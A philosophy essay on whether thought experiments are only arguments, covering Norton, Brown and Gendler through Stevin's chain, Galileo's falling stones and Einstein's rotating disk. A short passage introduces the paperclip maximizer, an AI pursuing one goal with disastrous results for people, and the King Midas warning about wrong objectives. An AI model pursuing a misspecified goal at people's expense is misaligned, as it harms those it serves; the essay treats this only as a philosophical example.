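# Are Thought Experiments Only Arguments? Norton, Brown, Gendler and the AI Stories of the Paperclip Maximizer and King Midas

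## The puzzle of learning from imagined cases

A thought experiment is reasoning about a particular imagined case to support or undermine a more general claim. Both scientists and philosophers use thought experiments. At sixteen, Einstein imagined catching up with a beam of light and found that he would see a motionless wave, which Maxwell's theory of light did not allow. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged a common argument that abortion is wrong by asking readers to imagine that a society of music lovers had hooked them up to an unconscious violinist, who would die without the use of their body for nine months. The physicist Ernst Mach often gets credit for the term, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996) traces it back at least to the Danish scientist Hans Christian Ørsted in 1811. Ancient Greek philosophers used thought experiments long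 before that, though they had no word for them.

Philosophers have not agreed on a strict definition of a thought experiment. In *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, a 2004 debate chapter, James Robert Brown does without one because he thinks people know a thought experiment when they see it. The philosopher Tamar Gendler gives a description that is precise enough for most purposes. In a thought experiment, someone reasons about a particular set of circumstances, which they imagine rather than observe, to confirm or disconfirm a hypothesis or theory. If the thought experiment is scientific, the hypothesis is about the physical world. A daydream about falling stones does not qualify because it tests nothing, and neither does a bare calculation of how a block would slide down a frictionless slope, because it needs no imagined scene. Gendler's description does not require that the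 case be impossible to stage, and some famous ones could nearly be carried out.

It is odd that anyone can test a claim about the physical world in this way. In an ordinary experiment, people arrange some circumstances and watch what happens. John Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, his reply to Brown in the same volume, points out that imagining the result leaves out the natural world, which is what made the experiment informative. Imagining an experiment ought therefore to be a waste of time. Yet people can form new beliefs about stones or slopes without measuring anything, and in the good cases those beliefs seem well founded as well as true.

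This is most awkward for empiricism, the view that all knowledge of the world ultimately comes from sense experience. Picha (2011), in *How to Reconstruct a Thought Experiment*, puts the empiricist's problem as a question: if thought experiments give us knowledge of the world, where did that knowledge come from? One reply is that some of it is a priori, meaning that its justification does not rest on sense experience. A priori knowledge in this sense need not be infallible, and thought experiments are not, so any explanation of their successes must also allow for their failures. For example, the Roman poet Lucretius argued that space must be infinite, because a spear thrown at its supposed edge would either fly through or bounce off something, and either way there would be more space beyond. Mathematicians have since learned to describe spaces that are finite but have no edge, just as the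 circumference of a circle has a finite length but no end.

Much of the dispute depends on what counts as an argument. An argument consists of premises and a conclusion that the premises either guarantee (a deductive argument) or make probable (an inductive one). People rarely state every premise they rely on, and the unstated ones are called tacit premises. To reconstruct a thought experiment is to rewrite it as numbered premises, including the tacit ones, and a conclusion.

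How a person reaches a belief is also separate from what justifies it. A chemist may discover the structure of a molecule in a dream and still need laboratory results to justify believing in it. Similarly, a reader may reach a belief about falling bodies by picturing two stones in the air, but it remains an open question whether the picture helps justify the belief or only led the reader to it.

### Stevin's chain

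The Flemish mathematician and engineer Simon Stevin (1548–1620) wanted to know how heavy a weight on one slope must be to balance a weight on another. Mach retells his solution in *The Science of Mechanics* (1883). Stevin imagined a triangular prism with a horizontal base and two sloping faces, one twice as long as the other. He imagined a closed loop of string draped over the prism, with fourteen equal balls spaced evenly along it. Some of the balls lay on the long face, some on the short face, and the rest hung below in a symmetrical curve.

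Suppose the loop begins to slide. Each ball moves into the place of its neighbour, so the arrangement afterwards is the same as before, and whatever set the loop sliding will keep it sliding. It would go round for ever. Stevin took that to be absurd and concluded that the loop stays still. Now cut away the hanging part. It pulled equally on both sides, so its removal does not disturb the balance, and the balls on the long face must balance the balls on the short face. The long face, being twice as long, carries twice as many. In general, two weights on slopes of equal height balance when they stand in the same ratio as the lengths of the slopes:

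W₁ / W₂ = L₁ / L₂

If the short face is vertical and the slope is twice as long as it is high, a hanging weight balances twice its own weight on the slope. Stevin got a quantitative law of mechanics from this imagined case without weighing anything.

Stevin's argument depends on the assumption that the loop will not run for ever, and Mach asked where Stevin got it. He answered that it came from experience, though not from any experiment Stevin could have named. Mach held that what we observe stays with us "uncomprehended and unanalysed". He called this store instinctive knowledge, and held that only a small part of it ever becomes articulate thought. It is mostly negative, because people can more easily tell what cannot happen than what must, and a chain that circulates by itself conflicts at once with everything they have seen. Mach thought we trust instinctive knowledge more than a single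 experiment because friction and other accidents obscure experiments, and because we don't feel responsible for having made up what we know instinctively. But he thought it could be wrong. He gave the example that people were shocked when they first heard that an electric current in a wire running parallel to a compass needle pushes the needle to one side, because the symmetry of the arrangement seemed to forbid it.

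Mach also explained why Stevin's reasoning seems to produce knowledge from nothing. The loop stays still because, for any ball that could sink, an equal weight would have to rise just as far, or a double weight half as far. This law of balance is already present in the motionless loop. If it did not hold everywhere, people would never have had the experience that makes a self-moving chain seem absurd. On this account, the thought experiment moves knowledge gained from experience from one part of the mind to another, which is consistent with empiricism.

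People can rely on experience in their reasoning without noticing, as Mach showed with a different case. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli believed he could prove by geometry alone how two forces acting on a point combine. He began with two equal forces at right angles and said that, by symmetry, the combined force must lie along the line that bisects the angle between them. Symmetry does determine that line, but we know only from experience of pulling on things that the combined force points between the two forces and not the opposite way. Mach wrote that without this tacit premise the proof fails at the very start.

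Mach left unclear what form stored experience takes when a person reasons from it. It could serve as a premise, such as "No chain moves for ever by itself", which would make Stevin's reasoning an ordinary argument. But Mach held that most instinctive knowledge has never been put into sentences, and a person who looks at the loop and feels sure that it will stay still may not be using a premise at all. Two people could therefore accept everything Mach wrote about where the knowledge comes from and still disagree about whether Stevin was making an argument.

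### Galileo's two stones

The case philosophers have disputed most comes from Galileo's dialogue *Two New Sciences* (1638). Salviati speaks for Galileo, Simplicio defends Aristotle, and Sagredo is an intelligent layman. They discuss Aristotle's doctrine that bodies falling through the same medium have speeds proportional to their weights, so that a body ten times as heavy falls ten times as fast. Sagredo reports that he has tested this and that a cannon ball of one or two hundred pounds, dropped from 200 cubits, lands less than a hand's span ahead of a half-pound musket ball. Salviati replies that no further experiment is needed, because a short argument will prove the point, "provided both bodies are of the same material".

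He first gets Simplicio to agree to two things. Every falling body has a definite natural speed, which only force or resistance can change. And if one joins two bodies with different natural speeds, the slower will hold the faster back somewhat, and the faster will hurry the slower along. Then come the stones. A large stone falls with a speed of eight and a smaller one with a speed of four. Tied together, they must fall with a speed below eight. But tied together they make a stone larger than the one that fell at eight, so a heavier body is falling more slowly than a lighter one. On Simplicio's own view the pair should fall faster than eight. (If speeds really were proportional to weights, as Aristotle held, the pair would fall at twelve, but the argument needs only the weaker claim that heavier bodies fall faster.)

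Written out, the reasoning uses three assumptions:

1. A heavier body falls faster than a lighter one.
2. Two bodies joined together fall at a speed between their separate speeds.
3. Two stones joined together form one body, heavier than either stone.

Assumptions 1 and 3 put the speed of the pair above eight. Assumption 2 puts it below eight. The three cannot all be true.

Simplicio, "all at sea", naturally objects that the small stone adds weight to the large one and so should add speed. Salviati answers that it adds no weight in free fall. A handful of hemp on top of a stone makes a balance read more, but if the two fall together the hemp does not press on the stone, just as a porter would feel no load on his shoulders if he were falling as fast as the load. Most retellings leave this exchange out. Salviati's answer is slightly at odds with the contradiction, which requires the tied stones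 to count as the heavier body. The most likely way to reconcile the two is that the pair is heavier on a balance, where Aristotelians weigh things, even though neither stone presses on the other as they fall.

Salviati then concludes that large and small bodies fall at the same speed, provided they have the same specific gravity, meaning the same weight for the same volume.

Two steps lead from the contradiction to this conclusion, and Norton, Brown and Gendler disagree about both. Step A is the choice of which assumption to give up. Nearly every reader gives up Aristotle's. But a contradiction shows only that at least one of the assumptions is false, and a stubborn Aristotelian could keep assumption 1 and deny that two stones on a string are one body, or that joined bodies settle on an in-between speed. Norton (2004), in *On Thought Experiments*, grants that a reductio ad absurdum, an argument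 that refutes an assumption by deriving an absurdity from it, leaves this choice open. He thinks the choice depends largely on how someone has set up the argument and on the scientist's wider interests. If so, we still need to explain why hardly anyone who has followed the story of the stones hesitates for long.

Step B is the move from "Aristotle is wrong" to "all bodies fall alike". Brown uses H for the speed of the heavy body, L for the light one and H + L for the pair. Aristotle's theory implies both H + L > H and H + L < H, which is a contradiction, so the theory must be wrong. Brown says it is then obvious that H = L = H + L. This doesn't follow logically, because speed could depend on something other than weight. Something else must lead the reader to the conclusion.

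### Same material, falling through a medium

Step B looks different depending on whether one means Galileo's conclusion or the popular version of it. In the popular version, Galileo proved by thought alone that all bodies fall at the same speed in a vacuum. In the 1638 text, the stones fall through a medium, in practice air, and Galileo limits the result to bodies of the same material. Sagredo repeats the limit a few pages later, remarking that Salviati can hardly want them to believe that a ball of cork falls as fast as a ball of lead. El Skaf (2018), in *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment*, complains that most philosophers on both sides of the dispute overlook the restriction. It also puzzled the historian Alexandre Koyré, who admired Galileo for doing physics a priori and found the mention of specific gravity "extremely curious" in an argument where he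 thought it did not belong.

It makes sense in light of Galileo's earlier work. He had used nearly the same thought experiment around 1590, in an unpublished manuscript on motion, and in 1553 Giovanni Battista Benedetti had already imagined two equal bricks falling separately and then joined. In Galileo's manuscript, the joined bodies come at the end of a series of comparisons with floating. A large beam and a chip of the same wood both float, and if the water slowly became lighter than the wood, nobody would expect the beam to sink sooner or faster than the chip. Galileo thought size made no difference in free fall either, for the same reason.

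*Spuntar lo scoglio più duro* (Palmieri, 2005) shows that the young Galileo nonetheless held that bodies of different materials fall at different speeds, even in a vacuum. He thought a body's speed depended on its heaviness minus the heaviness of an equal volume of the medium. Two bodies of equal size with heavinesses of 8 and 6, falling through a medium of heaviness 4, would have speeds of 4 and 2. In a vacuum there is nothing to subtract, so their speeds would be 8 and 6. Galileo therefore had the famous thought experiment for years while believing that lead falls faster than wood in a vacuum.

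He was not overlooking a contradiction either. Two stones of the same material keep the same specific gravity when tied together, so a theory that makes speed depend on specific gravity predicts no change in speed. If lead is tied to cork, the pair has a specific gravity between the two, and the theory gives it an intermediate speed, as assumption 2 requires. The theory is false, but the argument does not refute it. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks the thought experiment alone establishes that all bodies, whatever their material, fall alike. A defender can say that Galileo in 1590 had not yet seen everything in his own example, but must then explain what a reader sees in it that rules out his old theory.

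By 1638 Galileo had changed his mind, and he gave his reasons separately. Salviati compares how bodies move in different media. Gold sinks in quicksilver while lead floats, but in air a ball of gold falling 100 cubits would not beat a ball of copper by four fingers' breadth. Since the differences shrink as the medium's resistance falls, he concludes that all bodies would fall at the same speed in a medium with no resistance. Simplicio protests that he will never believe this of a lock of wool and a bit of lead. Camilleri (2015), in *Knowing what would happen*, treats this reasoning as different in kind from a strict demonstration that exposes a contradiction. It extrapolates from a series of real trials to an ideal case that nobody could produce. In notes written in the mid-1630s against the Aristotelian Antonio Rocco, Galileo wrote that he had to get past the hardest obstacle to reach equal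 speeds for all materials in a vacuum. He also recalled that reason, before any experience, had first persuaded him that bodies of the same specific gravity fall at equal speeds.

Even the restricted conclusion is only approximately true in air. When Simplicio doubts that bird-shot falls as fast as a cannon ball, Salviati admits that a hundred-pound ball will land about two finger-breadths ahead of a one-pound ball, but scolds him for trying to hide Aristotle's error of ninety-nine cubits behind those two fingers. El Skaf attributes the difference to air resistance, which slows a small body more because it has more surface for its weight. The argument therefore needs a tacit premise about resistance, since without one it would prove something not quite true. It holds exactly only in a vacuum, or for a reader who agrees to disregard an effect that Galileo explains later in the book.

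### Three answers

Norton, Brown, Gendler and James McAllister discussed these questions at a 2002 symposium of the Philosophy of Science Association. Norton holds that a thought experiment is an ordinary argument in picturesque form, so whatever it teaches about the world comes from its premises, stated or tacit, and ultimately from experience. Brown holds that a few thought experiments, above all Galileo's, give us a priori knowledge of nature through something like a perception of its laws. Gendler, in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998), holds that reasoning about particular things in an imagined scene can justify a conclusion that a straightforward argument from the same initial information could not.

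The same question arises for two stories about artificial intelligence. The paperclip maximizer is a very capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, with disastrous results for people. The myth of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and was ruined by it, is used as a warning about machines given the wrong objective. Nobody has observed either case, yet readers come away from both with beliefs about real machines, and we can ask whether those beliefs have any support beyond the premises one could write down.

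## Norton: a thought experiment is an argument

In 1991 Norton proposed that thought experiments are arguments that posit a hypothetical or counterfactual state of affairs and "invoke particulars irrelevant to the generality of the conclusion". Nitsche and Rodrigues illustrate these two conditions in *New Problems for the Argument View of Thought Experiments* with a case of Einstein's. A drugged physicist wakes up in a closed box in remote space. An outside agent pulls the box with a steady acceleration, so whatever the physicist lets go of drops to the floor as it would on Earth. The physicist cannot tell from inside whether the box is accelerating through empty space or standing on a planet. The situation is hypothetical, and the drug and the physicist are irrelevant particulars, since a layman knocked out by a blow to the head would observe the same thing. Norton did not intend the two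 conditions as a complete definition, because some arguments meet both without being thought experiments.

Norton makes several claims about thought experiments, and a reader can accept some and reject others. His thesis 1a, about justification, is that one can reconstruct every thought experiment as an argument from stated or tacit premises, and that the thought experiment supports its conclusion only as far as the reconstruction does. His thesis 1b, about what goes on in the thinker's mind, is that performing a thought experiment is carrying out an argument, though perhaps with some premises left out. Someone could accept 1a and still think that imagination works in some other way.

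The elimination thesis follows from 1a and the condition about irrelevant particulars. If the drug and the physicist contribute nothing to the general conclusion, the reconstruction can omit them. So an argument without the imagined particulars can show whatever a successful scientific thought experiment shows, although Norton grants that the argument may be harder to follow. His reliability thesis holds that people can use thought experiments reliably only if the experiments are arguments that justify their outcomes, or can be rebuilt as such arguments.

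Critics have sometimes taken Norton's view to be narrower than it is. Gooding, in *What is Experimental about Thought Experiments*, wrote that Norton regards thought experiments as disguised deductive arguments. Norton answers that he also allows inductive and informal arguments, and premises from outside any established theory. He also doesn't think that a thought experiment is trustworthy just because it is an argument. Thought experiments fail in the same ways as arguments, through a false premise or a fallacious step.

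### Einstein's rotating disk

In 1912 Einstein used an imagined disk to show that space may not obey Euclid's geometry for an observer who is accelerating. An observer on a spinning disk measures its diameter and its circumference by laying small rods end to end. According to special relativity, a moving body shrinks along the direction of its motion, an effect called length contraction, and does not shrink across it. Rods laid along the diameter lie across the motion and keep their length. Rods laid along the rim point in the direction of motion, so they shrink, and the observer needs more of them to get all the way round. Norton reconstructs the reasoning in six steps:

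- D1. In Euclidean geometry, the measured circumference of a disk is π times its diameter.
- D2. The geometry of a disk that is not rotating is Euclidean.
- D3. A radial part of a rotating disk moves at right angles to its own length, so its length does not change.
- D4. A part that lies along the circumference moves in the direction of its own length, so it contracts.
- D5. Therefore the measured circumference of a rotating disk is more than π times its measured diameter (from D2, D3 and D4).
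- D6. Therefore the geometry of a rotating disk is not Euclidean (from D1 and D5).

A rod moving lengthwise at speed v shrinks to √(1 − v²/c²) of its resting length, where c is the speed of light. If the rim moves at 60 per cent of the speed of light, each rod shrinks to 0.8 of its resting length, the observer needs 1.25 times as many rods, and the circumference is about 3.93 diameters instead of 3.14.

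The reconstruction is hardly longer than the story, and it clearly shows where knowledge of the world comes in. D3 and D4 rest on special relativity, an empirical theory, and D2 rests on ordinary experience of measuring things. The reconstruction leaves out the observer and doesn't depend on what the disk is made of. So far, this example supports thesis 1a well.

But other people imagined the same disk and got different answers. In 1919 Joseph Petzold wrote to Einstein describing the disk as a nest of thin rings. Each ring moves along its own length and contracts, while its radius does not, so the circumference is less than π times the diameter. A few years earlier Paul Ehrenfest and Vladimir Varićak had considered copying marks from the disk, all at one instant, onto a sheet of tracing paper that does not rotate. The figures on the paper are Euclidean, so Varićak concluded that the ratio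 is exactly π.

Norton argues that Petzold's version fails because it tacitly assumes that a rigid ring will stay rigid when it is set spinning. No ring could do this, because length contraction would shatter it. The problem with the tracing paper is that it records the disk as it appears to somebody standing beside it, which was not what Einstein asked about.

### Pairs that contradict each other

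Norton thinks any theory of thought experiments must handle cases like these, in which one thought experiment supports a claim and another supports its denial. At least one of the two has gone wrong, and the theory should explain what went wrong inside it, even if we already know from another source that its conclusion is false. Scientists expect the same kind of explanation when laboratory experiments conflict. When D. C. Miller repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment in 1921 and reported signs that the Earth moves through the ether, the medium physicists once thought carried light, Einstein suggested that tiny temperature differences had disturbed the apparatus.

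One of Norton's pairs concerns a helicopter. Its rotor produces lift by pushing air downwards, and if it moves a mass m of air each second at speed v, the lift is mv. In the first version, the rotor's radius is doubled and its rate of turning is halved. It then sweeps four times the area, but the air moves at only v/2, so it shifts a mass of 2m each second. The lift is 2m × v/2 = mv, as before. If this is repeated without end, then in the limit an infinitely large rotor that does not turn still lifts the helicopter. In the second version, the rotor does not turn to begin with, so it produces no lift, however many times its size is doubled. Norton argues that the endless doubling in the first version doesn't lead to a physically possible system, because lift requires a current of air and in the limit there is none.

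Lucretius's spear argument for infinite space also has an older rival. Aristotle imagined an infinitely long pointer that starts parallel to another infinite line and turns about a centre until it crosses that line. At any angle where the pointer crosses the line, it has already crossed it at a smaller angle, so there is no first angle at which they cross. Aristotle concluded that they never cross, which is absurd, and therefore that the universe is not infinite. The faulty premise is probably that a crossing must have a first position. It need not have one, just as there is no smallest number greater than zero.

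Someone who has written out the premises can search them for the false one. This is an advantage of Norton's view, though it doesn't make the search easy. In the disk example, the false premise was about what happens when a ring starts to spin, and Petzold's version leaves that premise out.

### The case for the view

Norton's main argument starts from the premise that pure thought cannot produce new knowledge, except perhaps of logical truths, and can only transform what people already know. For the result to be knowledge too, the transformation must preserve truth, or at least be likely to. Deductive arguments preserve truth, inductive arguments are likely to, and Norton knows of nothing else that does either.

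A rationalist such as Brown will reject the opening premise, and Norton does not try to prove it. He holds only that empiricism is by far the most common view among philosophers of science, so a simple account that fits thought experiments into it should be the default. Brown agrees and accepts that the burden of proof is on him.

Norton also points to the many thought experiments from physics that he has reconstructed as arguments, including ones that other philosophers had put forward as impossible to reconstruct. A single failure would refute thesis 1a, but Brown concedes that Norton has so far succeeded with every case he has examined. In *Author's responses* (2020), Norton wrote that critics had been looking for a counterexample for thirty years without finding one. Even so, Nitsche and Rodrigues report that most philosophers who write on the subject reject his view, usually because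 they doubt that it covers every thought experiment. According to the *Introduction* (2018) to a group of papers on the subject, neither Brown nor Norton has convinced anyone.

From the record, Norton moves to thesis 1b. If thought experiments opened a special channel to knowledge, it would be strange that the channel never delivered anything an argument could not. If a clairvoyant's predictions about you never went beyond what anyone could read in your high-school yearbook, you would suspect that the clairvoyant had a copy. Similarly, Norton thinks the simplest explanation for the match between thought experiments and arguments is that they are the same thing. He adds that we read thought experiments as words on a page, step by step, as we read any persuasive writing. Norton (1996), in *Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?*, even finds some support in the translation of Galileo.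 Salviati promises a short and conclusive *dimostrazione*, which could mean any way of establishing a result. The translators of 1914 chose "argument", and Norton suspects that they caught Galileo's intention.

The match would be more impressive if philosophers wrote the reconstructions before they knew the conclusions. In practice they start from the conclusion and look for premises that lead to it, and with enough freedom to add tacit premises, anyone can find an argument for almost any conclusion. This freedom is limited because the premises must be things the thinker already knew or had reason to believe. The premises for Einstein's disk plainly are. This is less clear for Stevin's chain, which relies on what Mach called instinctive knowledge. Norton treats this knowledge as a supply of premises. Whether people's minds actually use it that way is a question for psychologists, whose experiments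 bear on thesis 1b more directly than the texts do. Norton grants that it might be prudent to assert only 1a until psychologists have reported their results, but he calls this "unnecessarily timid".

### A mark of correctness

Norton's argument for the reliability thesis, which does not assume empiricism, starts from the fact that thought experiments sometimes mislead, yet people trust some of them. We might trust an oracle without knowing how it worked if its predictions nearly always came true, but thought experiments have no such record. Norton observes that almost every scientific theory, including badly mistaken ones, has had supporters who found thought experiments in its favour. So if we can tell good thought experiments from bad ones, the good ones must have some mark that identifies them.

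Norton argues that we must be able to find this mark in the text of the thought experiment. A reader should be able to judge the case without knowing that Einstein wrote it or consulting a list of approved thought experiments. Not every detail can be part of the mark, since it makes no difference whether Einstein's box is steel or brass. So good thought experiments must share a structure that can take different contents, as the schemas of logic do. The schema "All As are B; this is an A; so this is B" stays the same whatever A and B stand for. The structure must also evidently preserve truth or its likelihood, since otherwise it would give no reason to believe the result.

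Vividness does not distinguish reliable thought experiments from unreliable ones. Norton asks us to imagine an electric motor driving a generator, with wires that carry the current back to the motor and a shiny brass meter that shows power left over. We can picture this machine in as much detail as we like, but it still could not work. Anyone who thinks that imagining a scene provides evidence must therefore explain why it does so for the falling stones and not for the motor.

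### The rod and the slot

The thought experiment that Norton analyses most carefully is a failure. A long rod cut from a flat metal plate exactly fits the slot it leaves behind. Both are far from any gravity, and the rod moves towards the slot at a slant while staying parallel to the slot. Seen from the plate, the rod moves partly along its own length, so it contracts, becomes shorter than the slot and passes through easily. Seen from the rod, the plate is moving, so the slot contracts and the rod is too long to pass.

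It cannot both pass and not pass. Many people respond by concluding that length contraction isn't real, since if moving things kept their length, the rod would fit from either point of view. Norton writes out the reasoning that leads them there, in roughly these steps:

1. Seen from the plate, the rod contracts and passes through the slot. (From special relativity)
2. Seen from the rod, the process is the same, with rod and slot exchanged. (Symmetry assumption)
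3. Given this symmetry, if the rod passes as seen from the plate, it cannot pass as seen from the rod.
4. So the rod does not pass, which contradicts step 1.
5. Some theory of motion must give the same result from both points of view.
6. Only a theory in which length does not depend on motion will do so.
7. So moving bodies do not contract.

The false premise is the symmetry assumption. Seen from the plate, both ends of the rod reach the slot at the same moment. But in special relativity, events in different places that are simultaneous for one observer need not be simultaneous for another moving relative to the first. Seen from the rod, one end goes through before the other, so the rod and the slot are not parallel. A long rod can pass through a short slot at an angle. The rod therefore passes through on either view, and the thought experiment does not refute length contraction.

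Nearly every reader of Galileo's stones confidently gives up Aristotle's assumption. Readers of the rod and slot are about as confident in giving up length contraction, but they are wrong. They overlook the symmetry assumption because it seems so natural. Gendler thinks that imagining the case can guide the choice of which assumption to give up, and Norton asks how anyone could tell when it is guiding them well.

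However, the rod and slot also raises a difficulty for Norton. The reasoning is valid up to step 4, and the whole argument has as respectable a form as the one about the disk. If the mark of a good thought experiment were its logical form, both the success and the failure would have it. Stuart (2020), in *The Material Theory of Induction and the Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, makes the general point that a valid form is not enough to give us knowledge, because the premises must also be true. Norton does say that a good form justifies a conclusion only if the premises are true, but then a reader can't recognise a good thought experiment from its text alone, and has to know some relativity to find out that the symmetry assumption is false.

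### Reconstructing and doing

Brown's best-known objection concerns thesis 1b. We judge which of two people is bigger by looking at their shapes. Suppose somebody claimed that we do it by counting molecules, and showed that whenever we judge one person to be bigger, that person has more molecules. Brown points out that this would not show that we count molecules. In the same way, Norton could reconstruct every thought experiment as an argument, and the elimination thesis could be true, without thought experiments being arguments.

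The objection shows that 1b does not follow directly from 1a, but it does not count against 1a itself. It is also weaker against 1b than it looks, because nobody could count molecules by eye, whereas anyone can follow the steps about the disk. Norton requires the logic of a thought experiment to be simple enough for people to use without noticing. Brown agrees with this requirement and looks for a case that fails it.

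His example is a picture that proves a theorem about numbers:

1 + 2 + 3 + … + n = n²/2 + n/2

The picture is a staircase of unit squares, with one square in the first column, two in the second and so on up to n. A diagonal line cuts off a triangle that is half of an n-by-n square, and n half-squares stick out above it, so the staircase contains n²/2 + n/2 squares. For n = 4, the triangle has an area of 8 and the half-squares add 2, which gives the correct total of 10. The usual textbook proof of this formula is by mathematical induction. It shows that the formula holds for 1, and that if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next. Brown sees no induction in the picture. When he asks audiences of mathematicians, about half say they see it there and the other half insist they don't.

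Brown admits that this settles nothing. Another argument is much closer to the picture than induction is. The staircase consists of half a square and n half-squares, so its area is the sum of the two. A person who looks at the picture and understands it has very likely noticed this. Being able to reconstruct the picture as an argument does not decide whether noticing this counts as inferring or as seeing.

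Brown also objects that some thought experiments give us understanding rather than new conclusions. Norton agrees that his account leaves this out, but he sees no conflict. Students of physics often understand a theory only after working through derivations of results they already knew.

### Where the premises come from

One can also write up a real experiment as an argument. For example, the thermometer read 271 degrees when the sample melted, and the thermometer was accurate, so the sample melts at 271 degrees. The philosopher Roy Sorensen proposed that thought experiments are arguments if and only if real experiments are, which would oblige Norton to defend the odd claim that laboratory work is argument. Norton calls this an evasion. The claim that real experiments are arguments is obviously false if it means that they consist entirely of argument, and true but harmless if it means only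 that they contain some. The important difference is that someone had to look at the thermometer. Nobody observes anything in a thought experiment, so the corresponding premise has to come from what the thinker already knew.

Stuart doubts that it always does. He takes a case that Norton himself reconstructed, in which Einstein thinks about a magnet and a wire. The same current flows whether the wire moves past a magnet at rest or the magnet moves past a wire at rest, as long as their relative motion is the same. But the electrical theory of the time explained the two currents differently, because it held that a magnet creates an electric field around itself only when it moves. Einstein concluded that physics would do better without the idea of absolute rest. Norton's version starts from the premise that the theory distinguishes between two states of affairs that no observation can tell apart.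 It then adds a rule against such theories and some history of failed attempts to detect absolute rest. Stuart objects that most of this is not part of imagining the magnet and the wire. He thinks that imagining them gives us the fact that the two currents are equal, and that the argument begins only afterwards, with that fact as its premise.

An empiricist can easily answer the objection in this example, because physicists had been producing such currents for decades before Einstein wrote and did not need to imagine them. The objection is stronger when thinkers had never put the fact into words, or never believed it, until they imagined the scene. The reconstructed argument would then correctly show what follows from the premise but leave out how anyone came to be justified in believing it. Norton replies that the stories just take the reader through the steps of an argument, and that other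 questions Stuart raises, such as how people invent good thought experiments, go beyond the one Norton set out to answer.

### Induction and background facts

Stuart's main criticism uses one of Norton's theories against another. Since 2003 Norton has defended a material theory of induction, which holds that background facts, not logical form, justify inductive inferences. If a pure sample of bismuth melts at 271°C, we can infer that all pure bismuth does, but if a sample of wax melts at 91°C, we can't infer that all wax does. Both inferences have the form "some As are B, so all As are B". The bismuth inference is justified because pure samples of a chemical element generally have the same melting point, and there is no such fact about wax.

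Some thought experiments are inductive, which is a problem for the argument that a good thought experiment can be recognized by its logical form. In Einstein's closed box, for example, the physicist observes a few falling objects, but the conclusion covers every physical process that could take place in the box. This inference assumes that the observed cases are typical, and its form cannot guarantee that they are. Norton himself has warned that storytelling conventions leave people great freedom to decide what is typical and what they can ignore, and he blames the misuse of this freedom in a single thought experiment for decades of confused science.

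Stuart adds that Norton's case for his view is partly inductive. Norton has reconstructed many thought experiments and infers that all thought experiments can be reconstructed. On the material theory, this inference needs a background fact about thought experiments, just as the inference about bismuth needed one about elements. Where induction is involved, Norton can no longer say that thought experiments and arguments both get their justification from their form, which would once have been the natural answer. Stuart recommends that he keep the original view for deductive thought experiments and ask only for a reconstruction of the inductive step in the others. Norton would then have to give up the elimination thesis and thesis 1b.

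Norton keeps both views. He points out that many of the most famous thought experiments are deductive, including Stevin's chain and those by which Einstein established that simultaneity is relative, so the material theory does not affect them. For the inductive ones he admits "one casualty", the argument that the mark must be formal. He expects that it can be repaired by allowing for marks that come from background facts, but he has not done so. The background fact behind his own generalisation is that scientific thought experiments are few and philosophers have studied them thoroughly, so a counterexample would probably have turned up by now.

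Norton even thinks the material theory helps explain disagreements over thought experiments. Newton imagined a spinning bucket of water and explained the hollow in its surface by the water's rotation relative to absolute space. Mach, on a common reading, explained it by rotation relative to the other matter in the universe. Philosophers have no agreed formal test for which of two explanations is better, so Norton thinks it is more useful to look for the background facts that each side presumed. He expects these facts will soon show why the two sides disagree.

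This is a good defence of thesis 1a, since a reconstruction can include background facts among its premises. But the damage to the reliability argument is greater than "one casualty" suggests. That argument needed a mark that a reader could find in the text, and no text about bismuth or wax contains the chemistry that distinguishes them. Deductive thought experiments may not be exempt either. Norton (2026) discusses a suggestion by the critic Kao that something similar to the role of background facts in induction also arises in deduction.

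### How much the thesis claims

Norton's claim also depends on his broad view of what counts as an argument. Premises and inferences may be tacit, and diagrams may replace sentences. He counts as a logic any system that separates the form of an inference from its content and picks out the acceptable forms in some orderly way. The system does not need to use sentences, be free of contradictions, or have been written down yet. He does expect, however, that logicians, who have been codifying new patterns of reasoning for centuries, have already found the ones that thought experiments use.

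Norton would even count reasoning with mental models as argument. These are representations of a situation that some psychologists think people use in place of sentences. A person told that a fork is to the left of a plate and a knife is to the right of it may picture the three in a row and see that the fork is to the left of the knife. Norton regards the row as a template with three places to fill, and he regards such templates as part of a logic. He doubts that thought experiments in science depend on mental models, but if they do, his view still covers them.

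Stuart objects that on these terms every inference is an argument by definition, since a future logic could cover any of them. Nitsche and Rodrigues complain that defenders of the view never say precisely what an argument is. On one common definition, a set of sentences is an argument only when a thinker offers some of them as reasons for another. Someone who pictures the fork and the knife may not have offered any reasons, even silently.

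The breadth of "argument" matters most for thesis 1b. If the word means the deductive and inductive reasoning found in textbooks, 1b is a bold claim about the mind that experiments could show to be false. If it also covers the manipulation of mental models, 1b is much safer but predicts very little about what people do when they imagine something. It is also hard to describe what a counterexample would look like, which makes the claim that none has appeared in thirty years somewhat less persuasive.

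Thesis 1a keeps more of its content on the broadest reading. It still implies that imagining a scene vividly is no reason to believe what happens in it, and that every good thought experiment follows a general pattern that also works for other cases. It rules out an insight into nature that follows no pattern and that nobody can check. Norton thinks Brown's perception of laws is such an insight. If it turned out to follow rules, he would call it argument and say that Brown had needlessly added a world of abstract laws.

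## Brown: some thought experiments let us see a law of nature

Norton's thesis covers every thought experiment in science, whereas Brown's claim covers only a few. Some thought experiments destroy a theory and others establish one. Stevin's chain established a law of slopes where people had none. Brown calls a thought experiment Platonic if it does both at once, refuting a theory and establishing its replacement. He thinks these give us a priori knowledge of nature. His main example is Galileo's falling stones. Picha lists two more: Leibniz's argument for *vis viva*, a forerunner of kinetic energy, and the EPR paradox, with which Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued in 1935 that quantum mechanics leaves out part of reality.

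Brown does not think this knowledge is certain. The history of mathematics is full of false theorems, and he expects people to make mistakes about laws of nature too. He needs this allowance because experiments since the 1970s have ruled out the kind of theory that the EPR paradox seemed to call for, in which distant particles have definite properties of their own and cannot influence each other instantly.

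The claim is still bold. Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on free falling Bodies*, notes that if Galileo succeeded, he gave an a priori proof of a law with empirical content, which empirically minded people would find very doubtful.

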